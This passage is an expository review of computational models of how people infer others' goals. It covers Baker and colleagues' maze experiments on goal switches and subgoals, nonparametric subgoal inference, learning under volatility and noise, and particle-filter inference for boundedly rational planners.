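An observer who thinks the alien overlooked the gap would say that it wanted B before the turn, while one who thinks it switched goals would say that it wanted A or C. In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues asked participants about the alien's goal at points before the turn.

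Another 16 people watched 95 animations. Each showed the longest version of a path from the first experiment, and then a red cross appeared at an earlier point on it. Participants used the same scale as before to rate which goal the alien "had in mind" when it was at the cross.

A model with a constant goal cannot do well at this task because it makes the same prediction for every cross on a path, while people's ratings changed from one point to another. Participants saw the same complete path wherever the cross appeared, and these models use one final goal to explain the whole path, just as the fixed-goal model gave A a retrospective probability of 0.80 at every step in the corridor. Their correlations are still well above zero because they can predict that people will favour B on one path and A on another.

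| Model | Correlation with online judgments | Correlation with retrospective judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Switching-goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest-move heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Like the fixed-goal model, the subgoal model fails because its final goal is constant. Baker and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.78 for it in 2007 and a lower one in their 2009 paper, which does not explain the change. Both correlations are far below the switching-goal model's.

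Baker and colleagues call these results "definitive evidence" that people represent changing goals when they make retrospective judgments. The results do count against the explanation that people think the alien overlooked the gap, since people who thought so would also give the same answer at every cross. This makes the second experiment much stronger evidence than the first that people infer goal switches.

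However, the argument depends on participants having understood that they should use everything they had seen, including what the alien did after the cross. Someone could instead have taken the question to mean "where did it seem to be going at this point?" and answered from the movements near the cross. Their ratings would then vary along the path even if they didn't think the alien had changed its mind.

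In their 2007 paper, Baker and colleagues compared the second group's retrospective ratings with the first group's online ratings at the same points and found a correlation of 0.89. Although the first group had not seen the rest of the path, their ratings predicted the second group's almost as well as the heuristic did, so hindsight cannot have changed people's answers very much. The switching-goal model can explain this, because when γ is high, later movements carry little information about earlier goals. Another possible explanation is that many participants simply judged how things looked at the cross.

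The wording of the question and the design of the experiment may also have encouraged people to vary their answers. Asking what an alien had in mind at one particular point suggests that it may have had something else in mind at another. There were 95 trials but only 36 combinations of maze and path, so participants usually saw the same path more than once with the cross in different places. Participants who noticed this could reasonably have concluded that their answers were meant to differ.

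To limit the number of trials, the experimenters also left out judgment point 10, where people's judgments had differed most clearly from the heuristic's predictions in the first experiment. The switching-goal model still significantly outperformed the heuristic in the second experiment (p = 0.017), but there are no retrospective judgments for the most informative point.

### Taking the parameters literally

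The switching-goal model's best-fitting parameters were very different in the two experiments. They were β = 2.0 and γ = 0.25 for online judgments, and β = 0.5 and γ = 0.65 for retrospective judgments. In the corridor, lowering β from 2.0 to 0.5 would reduce the odds of a step towards the goal from about 55:1 to less than 3:1.

The change in γ is just as large. Under the 2009 definition, the probability of a real switch after each step rises from 0.17 to 0.43. A path of 13 steps has 12 opportunities to switch, so the expected number of switches rises from two to about five. It seems unlikely that people who watched an alien cross a small room thought it had switched goals five times.

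The difference between the best parameters for online and retrospective judgments is too large to be an artifact of the fitting. According to Baker, γ values between 0.10 and 0.25 worked best for the online judgments, and values between 0.4 and 0.7 for the retrospective ones. The best ranges for β did not overlap either. The retrospective β of 0.5 was the lowest value he tested, so the true optimum could be lower. The 2007 analysis also tried a β of 0.25, which fitted about equally well.

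Baker and colleagues offer several explanations. The instructions for the second experiment said that "the scientists are not sure how the aliens decide where to go", which may have led participants to expect erratic behaviour. People may also find retrospective judgments harder, and so be less sure of their answers. As for γ, they accept that the task may have biased people towards answers that fit frequent goal changes.

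These explanations are plausible, but they weaken the case for reading γ as a measure of how often people think agents change their goals. If changing the question can more than double γ, it partly reflects the question. The first experiment is less open to this objection. Its instructions said that each alien was moving towards a goal, which if anything suggests a single goal, and the best-fitting γ was low but not zero. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that people expect goals to persist but occasionally change.

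Baker and colleagues chose the parameters separately for each experiment, so their cross-validation does not test whether one set of assumptions can explain both. The 2007 paper lists the correlation for every combination of parameters they tried, which allows a rough check. The table below gives some of these correlations. Here γ is the probability of a real switch, so the latest-move heuristic corresponds to γ = 0.67.

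| Setting | Online judgments | Retrospective judgments |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2.0, γ = 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| β = 2.0, γ = 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| β = 0.5, γ = 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| β = 1.5, γ = 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| β = 1.5, γ = 0.67 (heuristic) | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The settings that best fit the online judgments do worse than the heuristic on the retrospective ones. A compromise such as β = 1.5 and γ = 0.50 fits both sets of judgments well, so people could have made the same assumptions in both experiments. But the compromise is barely better than the heuristic with the same β. When the switching-goal model and the heuristic must each use one setting for both tasks, their best average correlations are about 0.945 and 0.94. Most of the model's advantage in the overall correlations therefore comes from adjusting its parameters to each task. The main evidence that people use more than the latest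 movement comes from the ambiguous trials in the first experiment, where they remembered which way the alien had gone.

The heuristic still relies on the planner, so it is a demanding baseline for a model and more sophisticated than a simple rule of thumb. Its success suggests that people often need very little memory to judge a goal, but not that they can do without some idea of what an efficient route looks like.

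### Asking about the switch itself

In both experiments, participants rated the alien's goals but were not asked whether it had changed its mind. The researchers inferred whether participants thought so from the model that best fitted the ratings. A more direct test would show people the alien that goes over the wall and turns to B, and ask them whether it changed its goal, missed the gap, or was wandering.

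Looking at individual participants' ratings would also help, because an average of 0.5 for A could come from 16 undecided people, or from eight who were sure of A and eight who were sure of B. Someone who rates A highest at an early cross and B highest at a later one on the same path has at least given answers that imply a switch. The published averages do not show how many people did this.

Few researchers seem to have since asked people directly about goal switches, and nobody appears to have closely replicated the two maze experiments. The closest study used agents whose goals actually changed. IGERT's *Intentions in virtual environments*, a project page from an American graduate training programme, describes how Pantelis, Cholewiak and three co-workers built a virtual world of agents that looked for food, explored, attacked one another and fled. Participants watched the agents move and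 classified what each one was doing. They were right 52% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

In another version, participants made up their own categories of behaviour. The changes they perceived between states correlated with the changes in the agents' programs. This is closer to a direct test than anything in the maze experiments, because participants reported changes and the researchers knew what had actually changed.

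A Bayesian model accounted well for people's answers. According to IGERT, the model combined an agent's current action with the probability of each state given the previous one, as the switching-goal model does. The researchers fitted it to the agents' programmed states, not to people's answers, yet its output matched the answers better than it matched the states. Its success therefore cannot come from adjusting parameters to fit people's answers, which partly explains the model's success in the maze experiments.

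Fleeing and gathering food are different from heading for A or B. An observer can often recognise them from a few moments of movement, without working out a route. Switching between them also may not involve a change of mind. An animal that stops eating to run from an attacker has changed activity, but many people would say it wanted to stay alive throughout.

Planning was also easy in the maze experiments, because there was only one wall and participants could see the best route to each goal at a glance. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) found that a full inverse planning model predicted people's judgments less accurately as the task became more complex. A model that allowed for a bias in how people predict plans did not lose accuracy in this way. The proposed reason is that observers cannot fully recognise rational behaviour when the agent's problem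 is complicated. In a building with many corridors, an observer might see someone take an efficient but unfamiliar route and conclude that the person had changed goals.

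## Goal switches and subgoals

A commuter leaves her office, walks two blocks away from home to a market, then turns round and goes home. She may have set out for the market and changed her mind at the door, which would be a goal switch. Or she may have planned all along to stop there on her way home, which would make the market a subgoal. A single trip fits both explanations, but later trips can help tell them apart. If she shops there regularly, she will go back even when she starts from somewhere else, whereas if she changed her mind, she has no special reason to go near the market again.

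Baker and colleagues use a similar example of a commuter to show how evidence for a subgoal builds up. One small deviation from the direct route could be chance. If she goes a few blocks out of her way at the same spot and time every day, she probably has a reason. The evidence is stronger if she also passes through the market on days when she heads home from somewhere else, such as a doctor's office or a meeting.

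### A goal as a list of places

The subgoal model represents a goal as a list of places. The last place is the final goal, and the agent must reach the others first, in order. At any moment the agent heads for the next place on the list, choosing its steps by the softmax rule:

P(path | list) = Π P(a_t | s_t, next place on the list).

The agent's target changes along the way in both the switching-goal model and the subgoal model. In the subgoal model, however, it changes only when the agent reaches its current target, and the agent decides the order of targets before setting out.

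The prior over lists has one parameter, κ. In Baker's thesis, the agent keeps adding subgoals to the list, with probability κ of adding another each time, so the chance of exactly n subgoals is (1 − κ)κⁿ. Every place is equally likely to be a subgoal, and every possible final goal is equally likely too. At κ = 0, the model reduces to the fixed-goal model. The 2007 paper has a simpler version, in which κ is the probability that the agent has a single subgoal. The two versions differ little in practice because the 2009 experiments also allowed at most one subgoal.

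### What an extra stop costs

A long enough list of subgoals can explain any path, since it could name every square the agent crossed. Bayesian inference penalizes such lists without any additional rule. A longer list may make the path more probable, but it has a lower prior probability because there are many more possible lists of that length. Statisticians call this trade-off the Bayesian Occam's razor.

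If there are 50 places in the commuter's neighbourhood and κ is 0.5, each stop on the list multiplies the list's prior probability by 0.5/50, or 0.01. So the observer starts with odds of 1 to 100 on "home, by way of the market" against plain "home".

As in the corridor, the commuter steps towards her current target with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. Each of her two steps to the market leads away from home, so it has probability 0.2 if she only wants to get home and 0.8 if she means to stop at the market. Each trip therefore multiplies the odds of a planned stop by 4 × 4 = 16. Her steps after the market fit both explanations equally well.

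| Trips by way of the market | Odds, planned stop to no stop | Probability of a planned stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 16 to 100 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2.6 to 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 41 to 1 | 0.98 |

A longer detour is stronger evidence. If the market were four blocks away, one trip would multiply the odds by 256, as much as two trips to the nearer market.

The table compares a planned stop with noise. A goal switch is a stronger alternative than noise because it also explains the two blocks to the market. Under the 2007 rule with γ at 0.1, the prior probability of starting with the market as the goal and later switching to home is 1/50 × 0.1/49, or about 0.00004, and somewhat lower if the observer also counts the steps at which the goal had to stay the same. The list "market, home" has a prior probability of 0.0001, so the observer can hardly tell the two explanations apart after one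 trip.

Repeated trips help distinguish the two models. The subgoal model assumes that the commuter has the same list every day, so the factor of 0.0001 applies only once. The switching-goal model needs a separate coincidence on every trip, and three of these have a prior probability of less than one in ten trillion.

New starting points help by ruling out alternative stops. If the commuter always leaves from the same office, her detour may fit several stops equally well, such as the market, the cash machine beside it or a friend's house on the same street. A route from the doctor's office may cross the usual one only at the market. This rules out the other places, since a list of stops cannot be right if it includes somewhere she did not go. In 1958, the psychologist Fritz Heider described a similar cue, equifinality, in which people see an action as intentional when the end stays the same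 while the means vary.

These models also leave out habit, which an observer can help rule out by seeing where else a person starts from. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, point out that people often act from habit, based on past rewards rather than planning, and examine whether observers allow for this. A commuter might pass the market every evening only because she used to shop there. If she also went to the market from the doctor's, a habit of turning left outside the office would not explain it.

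A detour is evidence of a subgoal only if a shorter route was open. The 2006 paper describes an experiment in which infants watched an adult switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. When the adult's hands were free, most of the infants copied this method a week later. When she was using her hands to hold a blanket around herself, only a few did, and the others pressed the box with their hands. The infants seem to have treated using the forehead as part of the goal only when nothing else explained it. In a simulation, Baker and colleagues gave their model the same three curved paths with and without an obstacle. The model predicted that the next path would be straight if the obstacle had been present, and curved again if there had been no obstacle.

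### Predicting a route from a new start

The third experiment in the 2009 paper tested whether people reason this way. Baker and colleagues showed 23 people from MIT's volunteer pool animations of an alien moving to a small orange triangle, the only marked goal. After each animation, participants saw two possible routes from a new starting point, one direct and one that bent through a particular unmarked square. They rated, on a nine-point scale, which route the alien would take. Each alien made four trips, and its earlier paths stayed on the screen.

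The 2×2×2 design varied whether the alien's paths were direct or indirect, whether the room had a wall, and whether the possible subgoal was far from the triangle or near it. The far subgoal square was directly above the wall, and the near one was between the wall and the triangle.

| Wall | Paths | Did people expect the alien to go through the square? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Direct | No |
| Yes | Indirect | Yes, most strongly |
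| No | Direct | No, least of all |
| No | Indirect | Yes |

In the first row, all of the alien's paths passed through the same square, but the alien had to go around the wall, so the paths were weak evidence of what it wanted. In the second row, the alien started its later trips on the other side of the wall, so the wall no longer explained the detour. Expectations of an indirect route grew with each additional trip in both indirect conditions. They were also stronger for the far square, which required a longer detour.

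The subgoal model's cross-validated correlation with people's ratings was 0.96. The correlation was 0.54 for both the switching-goal model and the latest-move heuristic. It was −0.03 for the fixed-goal model, because that model always predicted the direct route, whatever the alien had done before.

The best-fitting κ was 0.6, but Baker reports that almost any κ from 0.05 to 0.95 did about as well, so the fit does not show that people expected six trips in ten to include a stop. Changing κ mostly adds a constant to the log odds, which does not affect a correlation. The analysis also standardized the model's log odds before comparing them with the ratings. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which paths make people expect a stop more strongly, but it provides little information about how much evidence they need before they expect one at all.

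### Why switching generalizes badly

The switching-goal model had no natural way to carry information from one trip to the next, so Baker and colleagues extended it to learn θ, the popularity of each goal, from the alien's earlier paths and use it to predict the next path. They also gave this model an advantage by restricting its possible goals to the triangle and the relevant square, while the subgoal model had to consider every square in the room.

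The model still did badly because θ contains no information about order. From the commuter's trips, the model could learn that she heads for the market part of the time and for home the rest of the time, but not that the market comes first. It would therefore predict that tomorrow she is just as likely to walk towards home first and then turn back to the market. The model fitted best when γ was high, which made the predicted routes unstable.

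This failure comes from the thesis version's rule for choosing a new goal, which ignores the old one, rather than from goal switching itself. A chain with a separate probability for each ordered pair of goals could learn that home follows the market and that the market rarely follows home. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* uses a small recurrent network to predict the current intention from everything observed so far. Such a network could in principle learn a whole sequence of stops. The subgoal model's advantage is that it assumes a fixed order from the start, so it can predict sensibly after one or two trips.

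A switching model that had learned the order of the commuter's goals could predict her route as well as the subgoal model does, but it would assign her a different goal when she left the office. In the subgoal model she already intended to go home, whereas in the switching model she intended only to go to the market.

### Choosing between kinds of goal

The switching-goal model fitted people's judgments best in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model fitted them best in the third. Baker and colleagues call this a puzzle and ask whether participants used different concepts of a goal in different experiments and, if so, how they chose between them. They answer that observers make inferences at two levels, inferring both the goal behind each path and the class of goals that best explains all the paths they have seen.

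The researchers checked whether this would lead to the right choices by calculating the probability of each experiment's full set of animations under each model. For every path, they summed its probabilities under all goals, weighted by the prior, and then multiplied across paths. They averaged over β, γ and κ instead of choosing the best values, so a flexible model gains nothing from parameter settings that fit badly. The table gives the logarithms of the resulting probabilities, and the highest number in each column marks the best explanation.

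| Model | First experiment's animations | Second experiment's animations | Third experiment's animations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching-goal | −641.9 | −832.4 | −294.3 |
| Subgoal | −651.6 | −860.1 | −236.5 |
| Fixed-goal | −773.6 | −1118.5 | −457.2 |
| Latest-move heuristic | −778.5 | −1068.1 | −391.5 |

In each experiment, the model that best explains the animations also best fits people's judgments. Small differences in the table represent large odds. If the values are natural logarithms, the gap of 9.7 in the first experiment favours switching over subgoals by about 16,000 to 1, and the gap of 57.8 in the third favours subgoals by about 10²⁵ to 1. An observer who started out undecided would have little doubt by the end of any experiment.

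But the calculation uses only the animations, not people's answers. It shows what an ideal observer would conclude, but it doesn't show that participants reached their answers this way. The agreement also extends only to the top-ranked models. In the first experiment, the latest-move heuristic explains the animations worst but was second best at predicting people's judgments. The fixed-goal model explains the animations slightly better than the heuristic but predicted people's judgments much worse.

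The three matches are also not fully independent, because the second experiment reused paths from the first. The instructions also differed between experiments. In the first, participants heard that each video showed a different alien with a different goal. In the third, they watched the same alien repeatedly and then had to choose between a direct route and one with a bend. Either difference could have led participants to think about planned stops before they weighed any evidence from the paths.

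A high score also doesn't mean that a model describes how the paths arose. The researchers built no goal switches into the first experiment's paths, but the goal-switching model still explained them best of the four models because it handled inefficient routes better than the other three.

A better test would keep the instructions and the question the same and vary only the other paths that participants see. One group could watch aliens that repeatedly pass through the same square, and another aliens that turn in unpredictable places. Both groups would then judge the same ambiguous path. If people choose a class of goals the way Baker and colleagues propose, the first group should interpret it as a planned stop and the second as a change of mind.

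*AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes its own model of an agent, including which mental states matter in the situation, and adjusts that model as it makes inferences.

### More than one list

The models so far give each agent a single list of subgoals, but a commuter may stop at the market on some days and the post office on others. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) allows any number of lists for each destination, and the observer has to infer how many there are and what is on each.

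Their model is "nonparametric", which here means that the number of lists can grow with the data. Its prior is a Dirichlet process, which favours reusing lists that have already explained other paths. When the model considers which list lies behind a path, it weighs the options as follows:

existing list: (number of other paths using it) × P(path | list)

new list: α × (average of P(path | list) over all possible lists).

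The parameter α sets how readily the model adds lists. Nakahashi and colleagues used 0.015, which with eight paths gives a new list a prior probability of about 0.002 each time the model reconsiders a path. Averaging over possible lists makes a new list even less probable, because most of them explain any given path badly.

There are many possible combinations, so the model samples them. It starts by giving each path its own list. It then repeatedly reassigns each path to a list and resamples each list to fit the paths that share it. After thousands of rounds, the lists that appear often are the probable ones.

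Twenty-nine people recruited online did the same task in a simulated warehouse with nine items and three delivery points. Each job had one or more lists of one to three items. A worker collected everything on one of the job's lists and took it to the delivery point. Workers could pick up extra items only if doing so added no steps, so an item on the worker's route was not necessarily on the list. For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight paths and inferred how many lists there were and which items were on them.

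| Model | How it infers the lists | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric subgoal model | Shares lists between paths | 0.973 |
| Independent | Uses the same planner, but treats every path separately | 0.644 |
| Copy | Assumes that every item on a path was on the list | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | Counts how many paths could have fitted each list | 0.267 |

The comparison between the nonparametric and independent models is the most informative, because they differ only in whether they share lists between paths. In one job, every path passed item 5 along with various other items. People and the nonparametric model inferred that the list contained only item 5, while the other models inferred more lists than necessary.

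Another job had two lists, one with only item 1 and the other with only item 3. Every path was an efficient route to the delivery point, so no detours revealed the lists. People and the nonparametric model still found both lists, because the workers passed those two items too regularly for coincidence. Subgoals can therefore be inferred without detours, which were the main evidence for them in the third maze experiment. Similarly, an observer could notice that a commuter always takes the one street home that passes her market, even though several others are equally short.

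The correlation of 0.973 probably overstates how closely the model matches people's reasoning. A worker could take at most one item from each of three rows, so there were 63 possible lists per job. Nearly all of them were wrong, and agreeing with people about the wrong lists also raises a model's correlation. The other models had the same advantage but did much worse. Participants were also told that lists existed, so the experiment tested how people identify subgoals, not whether they prefer subgoals to goal switches as an explanation.

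In a second study, Nakahashi and colleagues simulated a helper that watched a worker set off, guessed which items were on the worker's list and fetched one of them. Each delivery earned 100 points, minus 2 for every step the worker took. After seeing only a few earlier paths, a helper using the nonparametric model scored almost as well as one that knew the true lists, and its results varied less than those of helpers using the other models. No people took part, and the simulated workers always took the best route, which made their intentions easier to infer.

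Nakahashi and colleagues describe their scenarios as extremely simplistic compared with real behaviour. They single out the assumption that an agent picks a list without considering how efficient it is. For example, a commuter who needs bread will choose one bakery when leaving the office and another when leaving the doctor's. The model would treat these as two unrelated lists, although her subgoal is the same on both days.

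Later work has extended subgoal inference to richer tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić and Zoubir, 2018) uses inferred subgoals to predict an agent's actions in situations where nobody has observed it. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) replaces lists of places with short Python programs, which a robot infers from a few demonstrations. A program can express the order of the subgoals and also constraints that a list of places cannot, such as required relations between objects.

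## Goal switches, noise and mistakes

Even if she had not planned a stop, the woman who turned in the street may have had the same goal all along and gone the wrong way for a while. In the corridor, where the agent takes three steps towards A and then two towards B, the switching-goal model gives a final probability of 0.74 that the goal is B. That figure includes agents that wanted B from the start but first went the wrong way, so it is not the probability that the agent changed its mind.

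### The probability of a switch

To find the probability of at least one switch, the observer can work out how probable the path is without any switch, then divide by how probable it is overall:

P(no switch | path) = (1 − γ)ⁿ⁻¹ × Σ P(g) P(path | g throughout) / P(path),

where n is the number of steps and the sum runs over the goals. With γ at 0.1, the goal survives all four opportunities to change with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656. If the goal was A throughout, the agent took three good steps and two bad ones, which has probability 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.0205. If it was B throughout, the probability is 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0051. The average is 0.0128, and multiplying by 0.656 gives 0.0084.

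The forward recursion gives the probability of the path. At each step, the weights of A and B add up to the probability of that step given the earlier ones, so the observer multiplies these totals: 0.5 × 0.644 × 0.701 × 0.283 × 0.447 = 0.0285. Dividing 0.0084 by 0.0285 gives a probability of 0.29 that the agent never switched goals, and therefore 0.71 that it switched at least once.

The 0.74 probability that the agent now wants B is the sum of 0.68 for having switched goals and 0.06 for having wanted B all along. The probability that the agent switched at some point but now wants A is 0.03.

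The probability of at least one switch depends heavily on what the observer assumed beforehand. The table gives this probability for the same five steps under different assumptions.

| Probability that a step goes towards the goal | β | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any steps | | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 1.47 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

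If the agent gets only 60% of its steps right, the path provides almost no evidence about switching. With γ at 0.1, it raises the probability of a switch from 0.34 to 0.38. If the agent gets 95% of its steps right, the same path makes a switch nearly certain.

Very different assumptions can also lead to similar conclusions. An observer who thinks that agents are careful and rarely change their minds (0.95 and 0.01) puts the probability of a switch at 0.79. Another, who thinks that they are less careful but change their minds ten times as often (0.8 and 0.1), puts it at 0.71. This trade-off between β and γ is another reason for caution about the values fitted to the maze experiments. An observer who has to act on the answer also needs to know the consequences of being wrong.

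### Runs and scattered deviations

The order of the steps helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose the agent alternates, stepping towards A, B, A, B and A. If there was no switch, this path is exactly as probable as the earlier one, because it still has three steps towards A and two towards B. But with a reliability of 0.8 and γ at 0.1, the probability of at least one switch is only 0.38, compared with 0.71 when the two steps towards B came together at the end. This is because a single switch explains two consecutive steps towards B, while explaining every step of the alternating path would take four.

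An observer who watches an agent for long enough can therefore learn what kind it is. For example, suppose an erratic agent steps towards its goal 60% of the time and has a γ of 0.01, while a changeable agent does so 95% of the time and has a γ of 0.1. The original path favours the changeable agent by only 1.1 to 1. The alternating path favours the erratic agent by 17 to 1, while five steps towards A followed by five towards B favour the changeable agent by about 17 to 1.

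Researchers who study learning have worked on the same problem under different names. They call real change in the thing being tracked "volatility" and noise in the individual observations "stochasticity". In Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, the learner estimates a quantity that drifts over time, such as the average reward that follows a cue. If it knows both kinds of noise, the best method is a Kalman filter, which moves the estimate by a fraction α of each surprise:

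α = (w + v) / (w + v + s).

Here w is the learner's uncertainty about the quantity, v is the volatility and s is the stochasticity. With w = 1, v = 1 and s = 2, the learner moves 0.5 of the way towards each new observation. Raising v to 4 increases this fraction to 0.71, because old information goes out of date sooner. Raising s to 8 while keeping v at 1 reduces it to 0.2, because each observation is less informative.

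The learner usually knows neither the volatility v nor the stochasticity s, and both make observations more variable. Piray and Daw's model distinguishes them by autocorrelation, the degree to which each observation resembles the one before. A real change carries over to the next observation and so raises the autocorrelation, whereas noise affects only one observation and lowers it. The model estimates v and s together by comparing many candidate pairs of values with the data.

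This rule needs adjusting for the corridor, where the agent can step in only two directions and more switching cannot make its steps more variable. If r is the probability that a step goes towards the goal, the correlation between the directions of two steps k apart is

(2r − 1)² (1 − 2γ)ᵏ.

Switching and noise both reduce the correlation between neighbouring steps. This correlation is 0.32 for an agent with r = 0.8 and γ = 0.05, and also for one with r = 0.95 and γ = 0.3. The two agents' correlations differ over longer gaps. Three steps apart, the correlation is 0.26 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second, which switches more often. *Inferring the causes of noise from binary outcomes* develops a method for estimating both sources of noise from two-valued data of this kind, using a hidden Markov model with sampling.

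### Mistaking noise for change

Piray and Daw also simulated learners that could recognise only one kind of noise. A learner that could not represent stochasticity attributed all noise to volatility, so it learned faster when observations became noisier, although it should have slowed down. A learner that could not represent volatility made the opposite mistake and learned more slowly when the world changed faster.

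When inferring goals, the first kind of observer would interpret every mistake as a change of goal. The second would attribute real goal switches to noise and lower its estimate of β, which would make the agent's next switch even harder to recognise.

Animal experiments suggest that the pattern of surprises matters as well as their number. In one experiment, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock. Rats that then had a few trials without the shock learned faster when the shock later became stronger. In other experiments, animals rewarded on only some trials throughout training took longer to stop expecting a reward than animals rewarded every time. Piray and Daw's model reproduces both results. It treats a sudden departure from a stable pattern as change and steady unpredictability as noise.

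Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, tested people directly on this problem, and they give predicting another animal's intentions as an example of it. In their first experiment, 223 participants moved a bucket to catch bags dropped by an invisible bird. The bird's movement was the source of volatility, and the wind was the source of stochasticity. On average, participants gave new observations more weight when the bird moved more and less weight when the wind was stronger. But about 30% adjusted this weight the wrong way in response to the wind, and 35% did so in response to the bird's movement. Estimates for individuals are imprecise, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. But participants who adjusted the wrong way to the bird's movement also performed worse at the task, which suggests that many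 of their reversals were real.

In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning found that people were less able to recognise noise than in the bird task. Their 70 participants chose between two shapes whose wins and losses varied. Participants learned faster when volatility was high, but noise had no consistent effect, and more noise made them learn faster when volatility was low. Removing either kind of noise from an ideal learner did not reproduce this pattern, but giving the learner only a coarse sense of both did. The bird task may have been easier because its instructions explained the two separate sources of noise.

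A later task is similar to the corridor task. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) asked 723 people to guess which side of a beach a hidden sea lion was on, based on where its treasure turned up. The sea lion usually stayed on one side but sometimes switched, and waves sometimes moved the treasure. Fang and Piray analysed the guesses with a hidden Markov model and found that people updated faster when the sea lion switched more and slower when the waves interfered more.

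Some participants in the bird task consistently confused noise and change. Of the 2,532 participants, 526 responded clearly in the right direction to both kinds of noise, 349 treated noise as change and 315 treated change as noise. The rest fit none of these definitions. If observers of people differ as much, two witnesses who see someone turn in the street could reasonably disagree about whether that person's goal changed. None of these experiments tested this, because participants tracked positions and rewards, not an agent's goals.

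### When an error lasts

A run of consistent new behaviour distinguishes a goal switch from scattered mistakes only if mistakes are independent of one another. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, give the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. An observer might think the person had made a slip if they turn back after one step, but they more likely planned badly if they walk all the way to the bus stop first. In that case, the walk home is a long run of consistent new behaviour that looks like a goal switch, although the person still wants to catch the bus.

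Under a softmax model, that walk would be dozens of separate mistakes, so a better model has to allow a single planning error to last for many steps.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* describes such an agent. It keeps one goal but plans only part of the way there, acts on that plan and then plans again. Whenever it has no plan for its current situation, it draws a search budget η, the number of possible states it will examine before acting. The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution whose parameters make medium budgets more common than very small or very large ones.

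The agent then searches forwards. It estimates the total cost of reaching the goal through each state s as f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c is the cost of getting to s and h is a rough guess at the cost from there to the goal. It chooses which state to examine next with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/τ).

A higher τ makes the search more random. (The paper calls this parameter γ, but it is unrelated to goal switches.) When the budget runs out, the agent carries out the plan that leads to the last state it chose.

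In a maze with locked doors, the heuristic h might measure the distance to a gem while ignoring the doors. The agent could then use its only key on the first door and find a second locked door behind it. Such an agent follows a sensible plan at each point but does not look far enough ahead.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

The observer has to infer both the agent's goal and its partial plans, and there are far too many possible plans to check. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) therefore uses a particle filter, an algorithm that tracks a weighted sample of hypotheses and updates it with each observation.

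In the corridor example, a particle filter could start with 100 particles of weight 1, 50 for the hypothesis that the goal is A and 50 for B. After a step towards A, the filter multiplies the weight of each A particle by 0.8 and each B particle by 0.2. The A particles now have a total weight of 40 and the B particles 10, so A has a probability of 0.8, as Bayes' rule requires.

In SIPS, each particle contains a goal and a plan. The algorithm works as follows:

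1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior, and give all particles the same weight.
2. When the agent moves, check whether each particle's plan covers that moment. If it doesn't, run the planner with a new random budget to extend the plan.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation if that plan were correct. The observer's view may be imperfect, so a small mismatch does not eliminate a particle.
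4. If a few particles have most of the weight, resample by copying the heavy ones and dropping the light ones.
5. "Rejuvenate" the particles by proposing changes to them. One kind of change is a new goal, with preference for goals near the agent's present position. Another is a new plan from around the moment when the old plan stopped matching the agent's behaviour. A standard acceptance rule, Metropolis-Hastings, prevents these proposals from biasing the result.
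6. Add up the weights of the particles for each goal to get its probability.

The particles extend their plans only when necessary, so the observer never has to work out a complete route to every goal in advance. A particle can change its goal in step 5, which represents the observer revising a guess about the agent's goal. The agent itself does not switch goals in this model, because it has the same goal from the start.

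SIPS differs most clearly from a model with softmax noise when the agent retraces its steps. In the puzzle with the second key, the noisy-agent model's probability for the yellow gem falls slowly because the model assigns a fairly high probability to a series of slips that undo earlier moves. In SIPS, the randomness is in the planning, so a return trip is unlikely unless the agent planned it, and it would plan one only if it needed the key. On that path, the correlation with people's inferences was 0.99 for SIPS and 0.80 for the noisy-agent model. Over all ten paths in the pilot study, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.51.

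The next table shows how often each method in the paper ranked the true goal first when the agents were a quarter and three quarters of the way along their paths. "Advance access" means that the noisy-agent model could use the complete paths when preparing its calculations, which would be impossible in practice.

| Task | SIPS | Noisy-agent model | Noisy-agent model with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|
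| Taxi, 3 goals | 53%, 67% | 33%, 92% | 42%, 86% |
| Doors and gems, 3 goals | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 44%, 80% |
| Spelling with blocks, 5 goals | 78%, 91% | 42%, 56% | 73%, 96% |
| Computer intrusion, 20 goals | 65%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 94%, 100% |

The ordinary noisy-agent model did badly in the larger tasks mainly because its calculations did not converge, so those results are weak evidence about which theory of error is right. The version with advance access is a fairer comparison. SIPS beat it early in three of the four tasks but fell behind by the three-quarter point in all of them.

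The test also favoured SIPS, because its agent model generated the inefficient paths. On paths from five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter point 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% of the time in the spelling task. These results are better evidence that the model tolerates human error, though five people are a small sample.

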